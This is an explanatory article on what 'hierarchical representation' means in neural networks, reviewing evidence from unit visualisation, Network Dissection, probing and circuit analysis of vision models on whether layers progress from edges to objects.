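# Hierarchical representations in AI systems and how they are interpreted

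## What counts as a hierarchy, and where the idea came from

A hierarchical representation describes a thing in levels, with a fixed relation between each level and the next. In artificial intelligence, the term usually refers to representations in deep neural networks, which are programs that turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of computing steps. The common account is that early steps detect simple properties, such as edges in a picture or the forms of words in a text, and later steps detect abstract ones, such as the kind of object in the picture or the subject of the text. The term also applies to knowledge bases, where people manually enter facts such as "an owl is a bird" and "a bird is an animal."

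A deep network learns its intermediate steps during training, and a large network has far too many of them for a person to inspect one at a time. A reliable ordering from simple to abstract would make it easier to understand what the network has learned. But the word "hierarchy" covers four different orderings, and a network can have one of them without the others. For example, a network that computes edges before objects doesn't necessarily build the objects out of the edges, or group owls with ducks.

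### Layers, features and ways of reading them

A layer is one step in a network's sequence of computations; later layers take the outputs of earlier ones as input. Each layer contains many units, and a unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. In the standard design that the review *Deep Learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) describes, a unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum z through a simple function, most often f(z) = max(0, z). For example, a unit that receives 2 and 1 with weights of 0.5 and −3 gets z = 0.5 × 2 + (−3) × 1 = −2 and outputs 0. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the network's error on examples.

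The activations of a layer form a vector. For a layer of three units, it might be (0.2, 0, 1.5). A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and sometimes a single unit tracks it. More often, researchers look for a direction, which is a fixed set of multipliers, one for each unit, whose weighted sum with the activations is high when the property is present. The direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) gives the vector above a score of 0.12 + 1.2 = 1.32. If photographs of owls score high on that direction and other photographs score low, the direction is a candidate "owl" feature. One vector can score high on many directions at once, so features can occur in any combination, and n yes-or-no features can describe 2ⁿ different inputs.

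In transformers, the networks behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector, called the residual stream, instead of replacing that vector. If layer 2 adds the information that "owl" is a noun, layer 20 can still use that information unless a layer in between cancels it.

To find out whether a property is present in a layer, researchers often train a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the layer's activations and checks it against a threshold. For example, they might record a layer's activations on a thousand photographs, half of them with owls, train the probe to detect owls from those activations, and test it on new photographs. High accuracy shows that the property can be read from the layer, but not that the network uses it. Testing that requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activations during a run and see whether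 the output changes as predicted. Removing a true owl feature should lower the network's score for "owl" and leave its score for "teapot" roughly unchanged.

### Four orderings of one photograph

Take a photograph of an owl and a network that names what it sees.

The processing order ranks features by the layer at which they can first be read. If a probe can find edges in layer 1 and wings only in layer 6, edges come before wings. This is the most literal sense of "low-level" and "high-level", though authors seldom define it precisely. Lu and Yang (2019), in *Not All Features Are Equal*, argued that the two terms are too vague to apply. They proposed instead that a feature belongs to level k if the network needs k − 1 hidden layers (layers between input and output) to put it into a form that the final linear step can use. They illustrated this with an artificial task on three numbers, where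 the correct answer is 1 if the product of the first two is positive and the third exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A linear step can use the third number directly, so it belongs to level 1. The first two form a pattern that no straight line can separate, so they need a hidden layer first and belong to level 2.

Lu and Yang trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers on the toy task and inspected the weights. The first layer kept the third number separate, but the second mixed it with everything else. So a late layer can carry early features along with late ones, and a property may be present in layers other than the one where it can first be read. An early feature also doesn't have to be used to compute a later one. The third number comes before the pattern in the first two but plays no part in computing it.

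In a compositional hierarchy, parts make up a whole, as a wing is part of an owl. A network has this kind of hierarchy if it computes its owl feature from features for wings, eyes and a beak. Composition implies an order of processing, since the network must compute the parts before the whole. But a feature in a later layer isn't necessarily composed from part features in earlier ones. For example, a network could detect an owl in layer 9 from the texture of barred feathers, without using its wing feature from layer 6.

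An abstract feature ignores changes that don't affect what it represents. An abstract owl feature, for example, keeps roughly the same activation when the owl turns its head or the sun goes behind a cloud. It must also distinguish owls from other things, which a unit that always outputs 1 cannot do. LeCun and colleagues illustrate the two requirements with the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places may have hardly a pixel in common, whereas a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against the same background may be nearly identical. A good representation has to discard the large differences between the Samoyed photographs and keep the small difference between dog and wolf, a problem LeCun and colleagues call the selectivity–invariance dilemma.

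Finally, the is-a hierarchy ranks categories by generality. For example, an owl is a bird, and a bird is an animal. In each link, the more general category is the parent and the more specific one is the child. Knowledge bases state these links explicitly and include formal rules for what can be inferred from them.

These orderings are easy to confuse because "owl" ranks above something in all of them. It comes after edges, contains wings, stays the same when the light changes, and includes barn owls. But a wing is simpler than an owl without either being a kind of the other. Moving up from "wing" to "owl" takes us from a part to a larger object, whereas a move from "owl" to "bird" takes us to a larger class.

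Processing can even run from general categories to specific ones. "Animal" is more general than "owl", but a network might detect early on that a picture shows an animal, from fur, feathers or a pair of eyes, and use its remaining layers to identify which animal it is. A figure in the 2015 review shows a network's final output for a photograph of a Samoyed. The highest scores are for Samoyed (16), Papillon (5.7), Pomeranian (2.7) and Arctic fox (1.0), and neither "dog" nor "animal" appears among the scores in the figure. A network that has to name breeds must end with narrow categories, even if its last layers are abstract in the sense of ignoring pose and light.

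Abstraction and generality are the hardest pair to separate. A feature that fires on owls in any pose is more abstract than one that fires only on owls facing left, but it also covers more cases, so in a weak sense it is more general too. Abstraction means responding the same way despite changes that a single owl can undergo, such as pose and lighting, while generality means responding to more kinds of thing, such as both owls and ducks. A "barn owl" feature can be as insensitive to pose as an "animal" feature, even though it is less general.

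Other researchers have noticed parts of this confusion. *A Dual-hierarchy Semantic Graph for Robust Object Recognition* (2019) proposes a vision system with two separate hierarchies, one of an object's parts and one of its level of abstraction, and says that earlier semantic networks (graphs of linked concepts) typically merge the two. Yet its own abstraction hierarchy runs from a generic SUV down to one particular dented SUV, and it uses "abstraction" interchangeably with "generic" and sometimes with "invariance". It therefore separates composition from the rest but still treats abstraction and the is-a hierarchy as one. *The SP theory of intelligence* (2015) distinguishes part-whole hierarchies from class hierarchies and argues that neural networks represent both obscurely. That paper is promoting a rival system in which both kinds are explicit, so it has a motive to stress the contrast.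 The objection holds regardless, because a trained network comes without labels that mark one link as "part of" and another as "kind of".

### From the cat's cortex to the neocognitron

The idea that vision works in levels came into computing from physiology. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of forty anaesthetised cats while shining spots, slits and edges of light on a screen. They mapped each cell's receptive field, the region of the retina where light could change the cell's firing.

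They classed 233 of the 303 cortical cells as simple. A simple cell's field was divided by straight boundaries into regions where light raised the firing rate and regions where light suppressed it. The cell responded best to a slit or an edge at one place and one angle, and turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. They called the other 70 cells complex. One of these fired to a horizontal slit of light almost anywhere within a field three degrees across but did not respond to round spots.

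Hubel and Wiesel then proposed a wiring scheme. Cells in the lateral geniculate body, the relay station between eye and cortex, respond to small round spots. If a row of them feeds one cortical cell, that cell will respond to a bar of light along the row, which makes it a simple cell. Now suppose several simple cells with the same preferred angle and slightly shifted positions feed another cell, and any one of them can excite it. That cell will respond to the bar wherever it falls, which makes it a complex cell. Hubel and Wiesel had not traced these connections, and they warned that the proposals were tentative and should not be taken literally.

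The first step of the scheme, to the simple cell, is composition, since the spots are parts of the bar. The second step, to the complex cell, discards position. It groups instances rather than assembling parts, because a vertical bar at one position is an instance of a vertical bar, not a piece of one. Hubel and Wiesel saw that this broke the pattern of growing specificity from the eye inwards. The complex cells were "in a sense less selective" than the cells that supposedly fed them, and responded to "the abstraction which we call orientation" over a wide area. So in the model from which later hierarchies descend, "higher" could already mean either responding to a larger pattern or depending less on the pattern's position.

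Kunihiko Fukushima, at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned the scheme into a working program. He published a preliminary report in 1979, and *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) gives the full account in English. The network alternates two kinds of layer. S-cells, modelled on simple cells, detect a particular arrangement of features in the previous layer. C-cells, modelled on complex cells, respond when at least one S-cell in a neighbouring group that detects the same feature responds strongly. Fukushima stacked three such pairs of layers, so that each stage detected arrangements of the previous stage's features and tolerated a little more displacement.

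His example is the letter A. In the first stage, some S-cells detect the peaked top and others detect the joints lower down. C-cells pass on these detections while tolerating small shifts in position. An S-cell in the second stage responds only if the peak and joints are in roughly the right arrangement and features that don't belong to an A, such as stray line endings, are absent. In the last stage, one C-cell covers the entire image and responds to an A anywhere in it. Many letters share fragments, so the early detectors serve several letters, and the number of detectors need not grow in proportion to the number of letters.

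Fukushima tested the design on a 16 × 16 grid of inputs. He presented the digits 0 to 4 twenty times each, at random positions and without labels. Afterwards each digit activated exactly one cell of the last layer, even when it was shifted or slightly distorted. The network could also succeed with all ten digits, but only if he carefully chose the parameters and how the digits were presented. He attributed this difficulty to having too few detectors, and his computer lacked the memory for more.

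Training changed only the input connections to the S-cells, while the connections from S-cells to C-cells were fixed. The neocognitron therefore learned which features to compose, but Fukushima built in its tolerance of position by hand. It is good evidence that a part-by-part hierarchy can recognise shapes, but it is no evidence that a network would develop one without having it built in. Fukushima acknowledged that Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy did not hold in its original form, because physiologists had found, among other things, direct connections from the geniculate body to complex cells. He kept it as a sketch of the main flow of information.

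### The claim of 2015 and what it would require

LeCun and colleagues credit the neocognitron as a forerunner of the convolutional network, the type that came to dominate computer vision after 2012. Its convolutional layers detect local combinations of features, and its pooling layers merge similar features at neighbouring positions. They also trace these layers to simple and complex cells. The neocognitron had no way to train all its layers together towards correct answers. Backpropagation provided one by working backwards from the output error to find how each weight in the network should change.

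The review gives what has become the standard statement of the idea. A deep network consists of simple modules, each of which turns the representation at one level "into a representation at a higher, slightly more abstract level". For images, the first layer typically represents edges, the second typically detects motifs (small arrangements of edges), the third may assemble motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers would detect objects as combinations of parts. The wording is more cautious for the higher layers, which later retellings tend to leave out. The review adds that many natural signals are themselves compositional. In images, edges form motifs, then parts and objects, and in speech, sounds form syllables, words and sentences. This is a claim about the signals, and a network could exploit their structure without reproducing it level by level.

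As a claim about processing order, the statement requires that simple features become readable in earlier layers than complex ones, over many features and more than one network. To test this, someone has to rank the features beforehand using something outside the network, such as the size of the pattern in the image or people's judgements. If "high-level" just means "needs many layers", as it does in Lu and Yang's definition, the statement is true by definition and no experiment could show otherwise.

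Composition is a stronger requirement, and the review's wording is ambiguous about it. Every layered network composes functions, because layer 2 operates on the output of layer 1, even if the weights are random and the network has learned nothing. It may not compose representations, which would mean that a meaningful owl feature draws on a meaningful wing feature. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) grants that deep networks pool information from one layer into the next, but treats the claim that they compose representations as needing further argument. That argument could appeal to the networks' similarity to the visual cortex, to experiments on trained networks, or to the nature of the composition itself.

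Some quantitative evidence supports the comparison with biology. LeCun and colleagues report that when a convolutional network and a monkey are shown the same picture, the network's high-level units explain half of the variance in the responses of random sets of 160 neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. But this similarity at a late stage does not establish that both the network and the monkey reached it by first detecting parts such as wings and beaks.

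*Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2023) compares two hypotheses about how a network represents artificial data in which composite objects consist of smaller ones. The hierarchical hypothesis is that the network builds its representation of a composite object from its representations of the smaller objects, while the flat hypothesis is that it builds the same representation directly from the raw input. Both are consistent with a probe finding the parts earlier than the wholes. To tell them apart, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by removing the wing feature and checking whether the owl feature weakens.

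If the claim is about abstraction, testing it requires measuring how the activations at each layer respond to two kinds of change. From layer to layer, they should respond less and less to differences that don't matter, such as the owl's pose, and keep responding to those that do. The review claims that both happen, with each module increasing selectivity and invariance together. Which differences matter depends on the task. Pose is irrelevant to naming the bird but important for judging whether it is about to take off, so a layer that is abstract for one task may have lost information that another task needs.

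The review gives the least support to the is-a reading, because its sequence ends at objects and doesn't continue from owls to birds. The review's own picture of the Samoyed contradicts the crudest version of this reading, in which later layers represent broader categories. In a more plausible version, the relation between parent and child categories appears somewhere in the network's activations but isn't tied to the order of the layers. For example, the directions for owls, ducks and sparrows might share a component that the direction for "teapot" lacks. Or a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, might learn one entry for "bird" and others for particular birds.

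## Layer order in vision networks, from edges to objects

Most of the evidence about processing order comes from vision networks, partly because people can look at a patch of an image and say whether it shows an edge, a texture or a dog. Researchers work out what level of feature each layer represents in three main ways: they make pictures of what activates a unit, match units to labelled regions of images, or train probes for properties chosen in advance. The results consistently show colours and edges in early layers and objects in late ones, but they are much less clear about the stages in between. With some of the methods, part of the measured order comes from the method itself.

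### Pictures of what activates a unit

In a convolutional network, a unit applies the same small filter at every position in the image, so its activations form a map. A first-layer filter acts on pixels and can be displayed as a tiny image. A later filter acts on the activations of other units, so a person would learn very little from seeing it displayed. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) instead worked backwards from an activation to the pixels that caused it. They used an eight-layer network trained on 1.3 million photographs from the ImageNet collection, sorted into 1,000 classes.

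The procedure first runs the network normally on one photograph. To examine one activation in layer 5, it sets all the others in that layer to zero and reverses the layer's operations one by one. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, has no exact inverse, so the procedure records where each maximum was and puts the value back there. It then sets negative values to zero and applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, to reconstruct the layer 4 activity behind the chosen activation. It repeats these steps until it reaches the pixels.

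Zeiler and Fergus displayed reconstructions of the nine strongest activations for a random subset of units in layers 2 to 5, alongside the matching image patches. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 responded to textures such as mesh, and also to text. Layer 4 had units for dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had units for whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs in various poses. The nine patches for one layer-5 unit seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the unit was responding to the grass in the background.

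The nine strongest activations out of 50,000 test photographs show little about how the unit responds to the rest. *Striving for Simplicity*, a 2014 paper on a simplified convolutional network, points out that the recorded positions of the maxima come from a particular photograph, so the reconstruction depends on that photograph and does not directly show what the unit has learned. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, a 2018 review, objects that interpreting such pictures is subjective and usually rests on visual inspection by the people who proposed the method.

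In partial reply, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across three test photographs and recorded both the activity of the strongest layer-5 unit and the network's classification. The unit's activity fell sharply when the square covered the region shown in the reconstruction, so the reconstruction showed the right region. But in a photograph of a car, the strongest unit responded to the text on the bodywork, while the score for the correct class depended most on the wheel. So even a reconstruction that correctly shows what activates a unit can mislead readers about what determines the classification.

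Researchers can also avoid depending on a photograph by synthesising an image, adjusting its pixels until they activate a unit as strongly as possible. Using this method, *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) found edges and textures in early layers and recognisable objects in late ones. But according to *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, images synthesised for the lower layers of convolutional networks don't necessarily show edges, although methods based on photographs do show them.

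### Naming units by their best match

Network Dissection scores units instead of relying on researchers to judge them by eye. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) assembled a set of images with 1,197 labels in all. People had outlined objects, parts and materials in the images, and further labels covered colours, textures and scenes. The researchers ran a network on every image and found, for each unit, the threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of positions. They then enlarged the unit's activation map to image size and marked the regions above the threshold.

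A unit's score for a label is their intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area that either covers, with both areas summed over all the relevant images. Suppose a unit's marked regions cover 1,000 pixels, the dogs cover 3,000, and 400 pixels belong to both. The IoU is 400 / (1,000 + 3,000 − 400), or about 0.11. Zhou and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04, and named it after the label with that score. This threshold is low. If a unit's regions and the dogs have the same total area, the unit passes with less than 8% of that area in common. They report that changing the threshold alters how many detectors they find but not how networks rank against each other.

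To check the labels, raters also looked at the image patches that most activated each unit of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and wrote a short phrase describing them. Other raters judged whether the phrase fitted. The table shows how many units had descriptions that passed, for each kind of thing described.

| Layer | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene | Units with a valid description |
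|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 57 of 96 |
| 2 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 | 126 of 256 |
| 3 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 | 247 of 384 |
| 4 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 | 258 of 384 |
| 5 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 | 194 of 256 |

Colour units fall from 63% of the describable units in layer 1 to 6% in layer 5, while object units rise from 4% to 59%. The automatic labels also show more object and scene detectors in the higher layers of AlexNet and three deeper networks.

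The step from parts to objects is missing, though. Layer 2 has 22 object units and no part units, and in layers 3 to 5 objects outnumber parts by at least seven to one. That doesn't fit the 2015 review by LeCun and colleagues, which puts parts before objects. Perhaps raters wrote "dog" for units that respond only to a dog's muzzle, or perhaps the network has no separate stage for parts. The counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the early object units are the least certain, since raters approved the object descriptions 68% of the time in layer 2 and 90% in layer 5.

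The labels also depend on the activation threshold. When Zhou and colleagues lowered it to include weaker activations, more units received labels for colours and textures. Two units, one previously matched to paintings and the other to horses, both responded to brown things in general. So "horse detector" describes the unit's strongest responses, and the apparent rise from colours to objects depends partly on how much of each unit's activity the researcher counts.

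Another of their experiments tested whether single units match human labels better than mixtures of units do. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer, which replaces each unit with a weighted mixture of all of them. This loses no information, because the reverse rotation restores the original activations. The number of different labels with a matching unit fell by 80%, but it should have stayed about the same if all directions were equally meaningful. When they retrained the layers above, the network still reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotated activations, compared with 51.9% without rotation.

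AlexNet's individual units match human labels far better than random directions do, but the network doesn't need that match to classify well. A layer could contain plenty of information about objects in combinations of units and still have few detectors. Differences between layers in the number of detectors may therefore reflect how well each layer separates its information into individual units, as well as what information it has.

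The method's best-known weakness, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledged, is its fixed list of labels. A unit that responds to the corner of a room gets no name if "corner of a room" isn't on the list, and a unit for the leg of a wooden stool may score too low on "chair" to get that label. One remedy is a longer list, which researchers have since tried on a newer kind of network.

### The same order in transformers

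The design of a convolutional network guarantees some progression from small patterns to large ones, because a first-layer filter that covers 7 × 7 pixels cannot detect a dog. A vision transformer, by contrast, cuts the image into patches, gives each patch a vector, and uses an operation called attention to let every patch take in information from every other, starting in the first layer. If a transformer still detects simple things first, training must have produced that order.

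Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, examined four vision transformers with the same 12-layer design but different training, along with ResNet50, a convolutional network. They labeled each unit with one of the 20,000 most common English words, using CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. The method takes the images that activate a unit most and finds the word that CLIP associates with those images more than with images in general.

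Colours were the main category in the first layer of all four transformers and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated the later ones. ResNet50 showed the same general pattern. Early layers had fewer than 100 different labels, and many of their units duplicated each other. In the first layer of one transformer, for example, 19 units had the label "green". The number of different labels roughly doubled in later layers.

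The labels could come only from a list of 20,000 words, and Dorszewski and colleagues analysed only the more reliably labelled units, about 310 to 330 of the 768 in each transformer layer. They cite a user study by the labelling method's developers in which 55–80% of the labels fitted and 20–30% of units had no simple label.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) did not use a preset list of concepts. It trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer of three vision transformers, and people then described 200 dictionary entries, or latents, per layer, about 6,600 in total. The early layers again had latents for colours and lines, and the later ones had latents for objects. One early latent responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fell entirely within one patch. A latent in layer 5 responded to the foreheads of many kinds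 of animal.

The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, both for the authors and for 16 non-specialists who rated latents and ordinary units without knowing which were which. Some middle-layer latents seemed to represent the gap between two objects, or a vanishing point. A fixed vocabulary of concepts would probably have missed these or given them poorly fitting labels, which is a reason to doubt simple accounts in which the middle layers represent object parts.

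Transformers resemble convolutional networks less when one compares entire layers. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) measured how similar each layer's activations were for every pair of images in a set, and treated two layers as alike if the same pairs were similar in both. Early and late layers differed markedly in ResNets but were much more alike in transformers. The lowest quarter of a transformer's layers matched roughly the lower half of a ResNet's.

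The residual stream explains much of this. Raghu and colleagues trained transformers in which one block lacked the connection that carries the stream past it, and the layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it. So a late layer in an ordinary transformer retains much of the information from early layers. The unit labels of Dorszewski and colleagues describe what each block adds to the stream, so colour information may still be present near the end even though few units there are labelled as colour units.

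Raghu and colleagues also measured how far attention reaches. In the lowest layers of well-trained transformers, some attention components attended to nearby patches and others to the entire image, while in the highest layers all of them attended widely. Large transformers trained only on ImageNet, without a much bigger collection of photographs, did not learn to attend locally in their early layers and performed much worse. Starting with local patterns therefore seems useful for vision, but a transformer has to learn to do this, which requires enough data.

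### Probing for boundaries and depth

Labels for single units miss information spread across a layer, while linear probes read all the units at once. Probes also let a researcher rank properties in advance. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) chose two properties that differ in how much of the image they depend on. Detecting whether a patch contains an object's boundary depends mostly on the patch's immediate surroundings, whereas estimating how far away a surface is depends on perspective, on which objects hide others, and on their relative sizes.

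The network was a vision transformer with 12 layers, trained only to classify images. Sanghavi divided each image into 196 patches and trained separate probes on the patch vectors at each layer, where layer 0 means the vectors before any attention. She scored the boundary probes by average precision, which is 1 if the probe ranks every boundary patch above every other patch. Guessing would score about 0.34, the share of boundary patches in the test images. The depth probes were scored by average error in units of ten metres, so 0.0875 means 87.5 centimetres.

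| Layer | Boundaries: average precision (higher is better) | Depth: average error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 0.1127 |
| 3 | 0.817 | 0.1076 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.0875 |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.0878 |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.0875 |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.0992 |

Sanghavi reports that a probe reads boundaries best at layer 5 and depth best at layer 8, and concludes that a spatial hierarchy separates them by two to three layers. This gap is doubtful because the depth error is 0.0875 at both layers. A larger probe, with its own hidden layer, read boundaries best at layers 6 and 7 and depth best at layer 6, so depth did not peak later than boundaries.

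The evidence is better on when each property first becomes readable, which can be well before it is most readable. By layer 3, boundary reading had made 96% of its total improvement over layer 0, while depth reading had made only 20%. At layer 4, the depth error dropped to 0.0887, bringing depth reading to 95% of its total improvement. So boundaries became readable before depth, but perhaps by only one layer. This result comes from a single network, and the depth test used only indoor scenes.

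Both readings get worse at layer 12. A probe for boundaries scores 0.617 on the trained network there, barely above the 0.593 it scores on the same network with random weights. Sanghavi suggests that the last layer specialises in telling classes apart and discards geometry. Whatever the cause, not every "high-level" property is easiest to read from the highest layer, and in this network depth is easiest to read from the middle layers.

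### What a probe can read and what the network uses

Even when a probe succeeds, the network may not use the information the probe reads. The probe may also have learned the answers itself, relying little on the layer's activations.

Control tasks help distinguish what a layer represents from what a probe has memorised. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed them for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Probes of these models often identify a word's part of speech, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe could memorise that "walk" is a verb even if the layer represents nothing about grammar. To measure this, the researcher gives each word a random label, the same one wherever it occurs, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on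 the control task. If a probe gets 97% on the real task and 90% on the control, its selectivity is only 7 points, and much of its success could be memorisation.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than larger probes at similar accuracy, which is one argument for keeping probes simple. They also found that a layer of a trained language model and a random representation gave similar accuracy on parts of speech, but the trained layer gave much higher selectivity.

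Researchers disagree about how to interpret selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, takes a high value to show that the layer genuinely encodes the property. This assumes that control accuracy depends only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption by running control tasks on a model with random weights, and control accuracy dropped substantially. Control accuracy therefore also depends on the layer, and subtracting it can penalise a layer merely for making words easy to tell apart. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks may be trivial because each word always gets the same label, which removes the ambiguity of real language.

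Sanghavi used a different control, keeping the real labels and randomising the network's weights. Linear depth probes on this random network had errors of about 0.11 to 0.12 at the tabulated layers, higher than with the trained weights, so training does help. The probes still did better than guessing the average depth, probably because the bottom of an indoor photograph tends to be closer to the camera than the top and the network receives each patch's position.

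None of these controls shows that a network uses what the probe reads. To test this more directly, Sanghavi removed the direction that the depth probe relied on. In the earlier example, the vector (0.2, 0, 1.5) scored 1.32 on the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Subtracting 1.32 times that direction leaves (−0.592, 0, 0.444), which scores 0 but is otherwise unchanged. At layer 5, removing the probe's direction raised its depth error from 0.0875 to 0.2291 (about 0.9 to 2.3 metres), while removing random directions made almost no difference.

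This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe will fail without the direction it reads. Sanghavi concedes that the experiment shows what the probe depends on, not that the network uses depth to classify. The experiment did not measure the class score, which would show whether the network still recognises a chair after the depth direction is removed.

A second intervention swapped the depth component between images at one layer and measured the effect on probes at later layers. A swap at layer 8 kept 76% of its effect at layer 9 and 18% at layer 12, whereas a swap at layer 1 kept only 12% at layer 2. Sanghavi infers that the network partly recomputes depth at each layer. Later layers may also represent depth along a different direction, so their probes would miss a swapped component that the residual stream still carried. Neither explanation shows that depth affects the network's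 answer.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* tests whether vision transformers use the information in their latents to classify images. For each of 1,500 images, the authors kept active the latents with the largest estimated effect on the correct class and set the others to their median values. In the transformer trained on labelled images, the selected latents preserved 94% of the class score, averaged over selections of different sizes, compared with 30% for random latents. So the selected latents carry information that the network uses for classification.

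### Links between concepts in different layers

We can't tell from the order of layers alone which early features contribute to which late ones. In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) tried to map those contributions without a list of labels. They started with 50 photographs of one class. In the last layer under study, they grouped neighbouring positions with similar activations into regions. They then grouped positions within each region using the activations of the next earlier layer, and repeated this down to the earliest layer studied. Finally, they cut out the regions, ran each through the network separately, and clustered the results across photographs. Each cluster counts as a concept, such as "tree branch".

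To link two concepts, they trained a linear classifier to separate the earlier concept's regions from random images, which gives a direction in the earlier layer. For each region of the later concept, they calculated whether a small step in that direction would bring the later layer's activations closer to the later concept's centre. The link's weight is the fraction of regions for which it would, so 45 out of 50 regions gives a weight of 0.9.

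For the class "jay" in the convolutional network GoogLeNet, the last layer studied had two bird concepts, one for blue jays and one for other jays, and two background concepts. The bird concepts drew on bird parts in the middle layer but also on branches and background, while the background concepts drew only on branches and leaves. So the links between layers include both a bird's parts and what tends to surround it in photographs.

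Across 50 classes, Kowal and colleagues found many weakly linked concepts in early layers and fewer, more strongly linked ones in late layers. By the end, there were about two concepts per class, typically the object and its background. Dorszewski and colleagues found more labels in later layers, which seems to contradict this, but they counted labels over a wide range of images, while Kowal and colleagues counted concepts within one class at a time. Both results would follow if classes share colours and textures in early layers and have their own concepts in later ones.

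They also found that, in the last layer, the strength of the links to the class varied more in transformers than in convolutional networks. In one pair of maps for "tow truck", over half of the convolutional network's late-layer concepts were background, but only one of the transformer's was.

The main objection is that the method guarantees some of the hierarchy it displays. It cuts earlier regions out of later ones, so early concepts are bound to be smaller. In ResNet50, the average region grew from 4% of the image in the first layer studied to 48% in the fourth, and Kowal and colleagues say this growth is expected by design. The link weights are better evidence because they are calculated separately and a statistical test against random images filters out the weak ones. But they are based on the predicted effects of small changes, not on changing an early concept and observing a later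 one.

Kowal and colleagues suppressed one randomly chosen concept in each of four layers, and accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions. This shows that the network uses the concepts, but it doesn't test any particular link between concepts. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* comes closer by testing circuits, which are sets of latents joined across layers. In the transformer trained on labelled images, removing a circuit's latents at one layer reduced the activation of its later latents by about 55% on average. The reduction was 36% in randomly chosen circuits, so a good part of the effect doesn't depend on finding the right links.

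## How networks build wholes from parts

Removing a circuit's latents can show that later features depend on earlier ones, but not how the earlier ones combine. Mathematically, composition is a chain of local functions that each compute one higher feature from a small group of lower ones. One function might compute "head" from "eye" and "beak", and a later one might compute "owl" from "head" and "wing".

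Suppose an input consists of eight symbols, x₁ to x₈, and each function takes two:

label = g₃(g₂(g₁(x₁, x₂), g₁(x₃, x₄)), g₂(g₁(x₅, x₆), g₁(x₇, x₈)))

If there are eight possible symbols at every level, lookup tables for g₁, g₂ and g₃ have 8 × 8 = 64 entries each, or 192 in total. A single table mapping every possible input to its label would need 8⁸ = 16,777,216. A task with this structure is therefore much simpler than it looks from the input alone, but a learner benefits only if it finds the intermediate functions, which the training labels don't specify.

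### A car detector in InceptionV1

The most direct way to look for such functions is to read a network's weights. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues did this in *Zoom In* (2020) for InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), where Kowal and colleagues later mapped the concepts for "jay". The connection between two units in neighbouring convolutional layers is a small grid of weights, such as 5 × 5, with one weight for each relative position. Positive weights raise the later unit's activation, and negative ones lower it.

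Their best-tested example is a family of units that respond to curved boundaries, each at its own orientation. The main inputs to these units are line detectors and cruder curve detectors. When a crude detector has the same orientation as the later unit, the positive weights connecting them are arranged in a curve, so the later unit responds to short curved pieces that line up along a longer one. Crude detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve. Olah and colleagues then used this description to set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the handmade version largely reproduced the original's behaviour.

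One unit in a later layer detects cars by combining window and wheel detectors from earlier layers. It responds to windows in the upper part of the region it covers and to wheels in the lower part, so it depends on the arrangement of the parts as well as their presence, as Fukushima's S-cells did for the letter A. Here part detectors feed an object detector, a stage that hardly showed up in the unit counts of Zhou and colleagues.

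Some links between layers merge variants of one thing instead of assembling parts. InceptionV1, for example, has separate pathways for dogs' heads that face left and dogs' heads that face right. The two pathways inhibit each other over several layers and then feed units that respond to both. This last step merges the variants, as Hubel and Wiesel proposed that complex cells do.

The evidence for the car and the dog's head is weaker than the evidence for curves. It comes from reading the weights, and Olah and colleagues left testing the dog circuit by editing its weights for later work. They also chose only a few circuits from one network, so their examples show that composition occurs in that network but not how much of the network works that way.

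One layer after the car detector, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect other things, especially dogs, and has no unit for cars alone. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves units. As long as cars and dogs don't appear in the same picture, later layers can still distinguish them.

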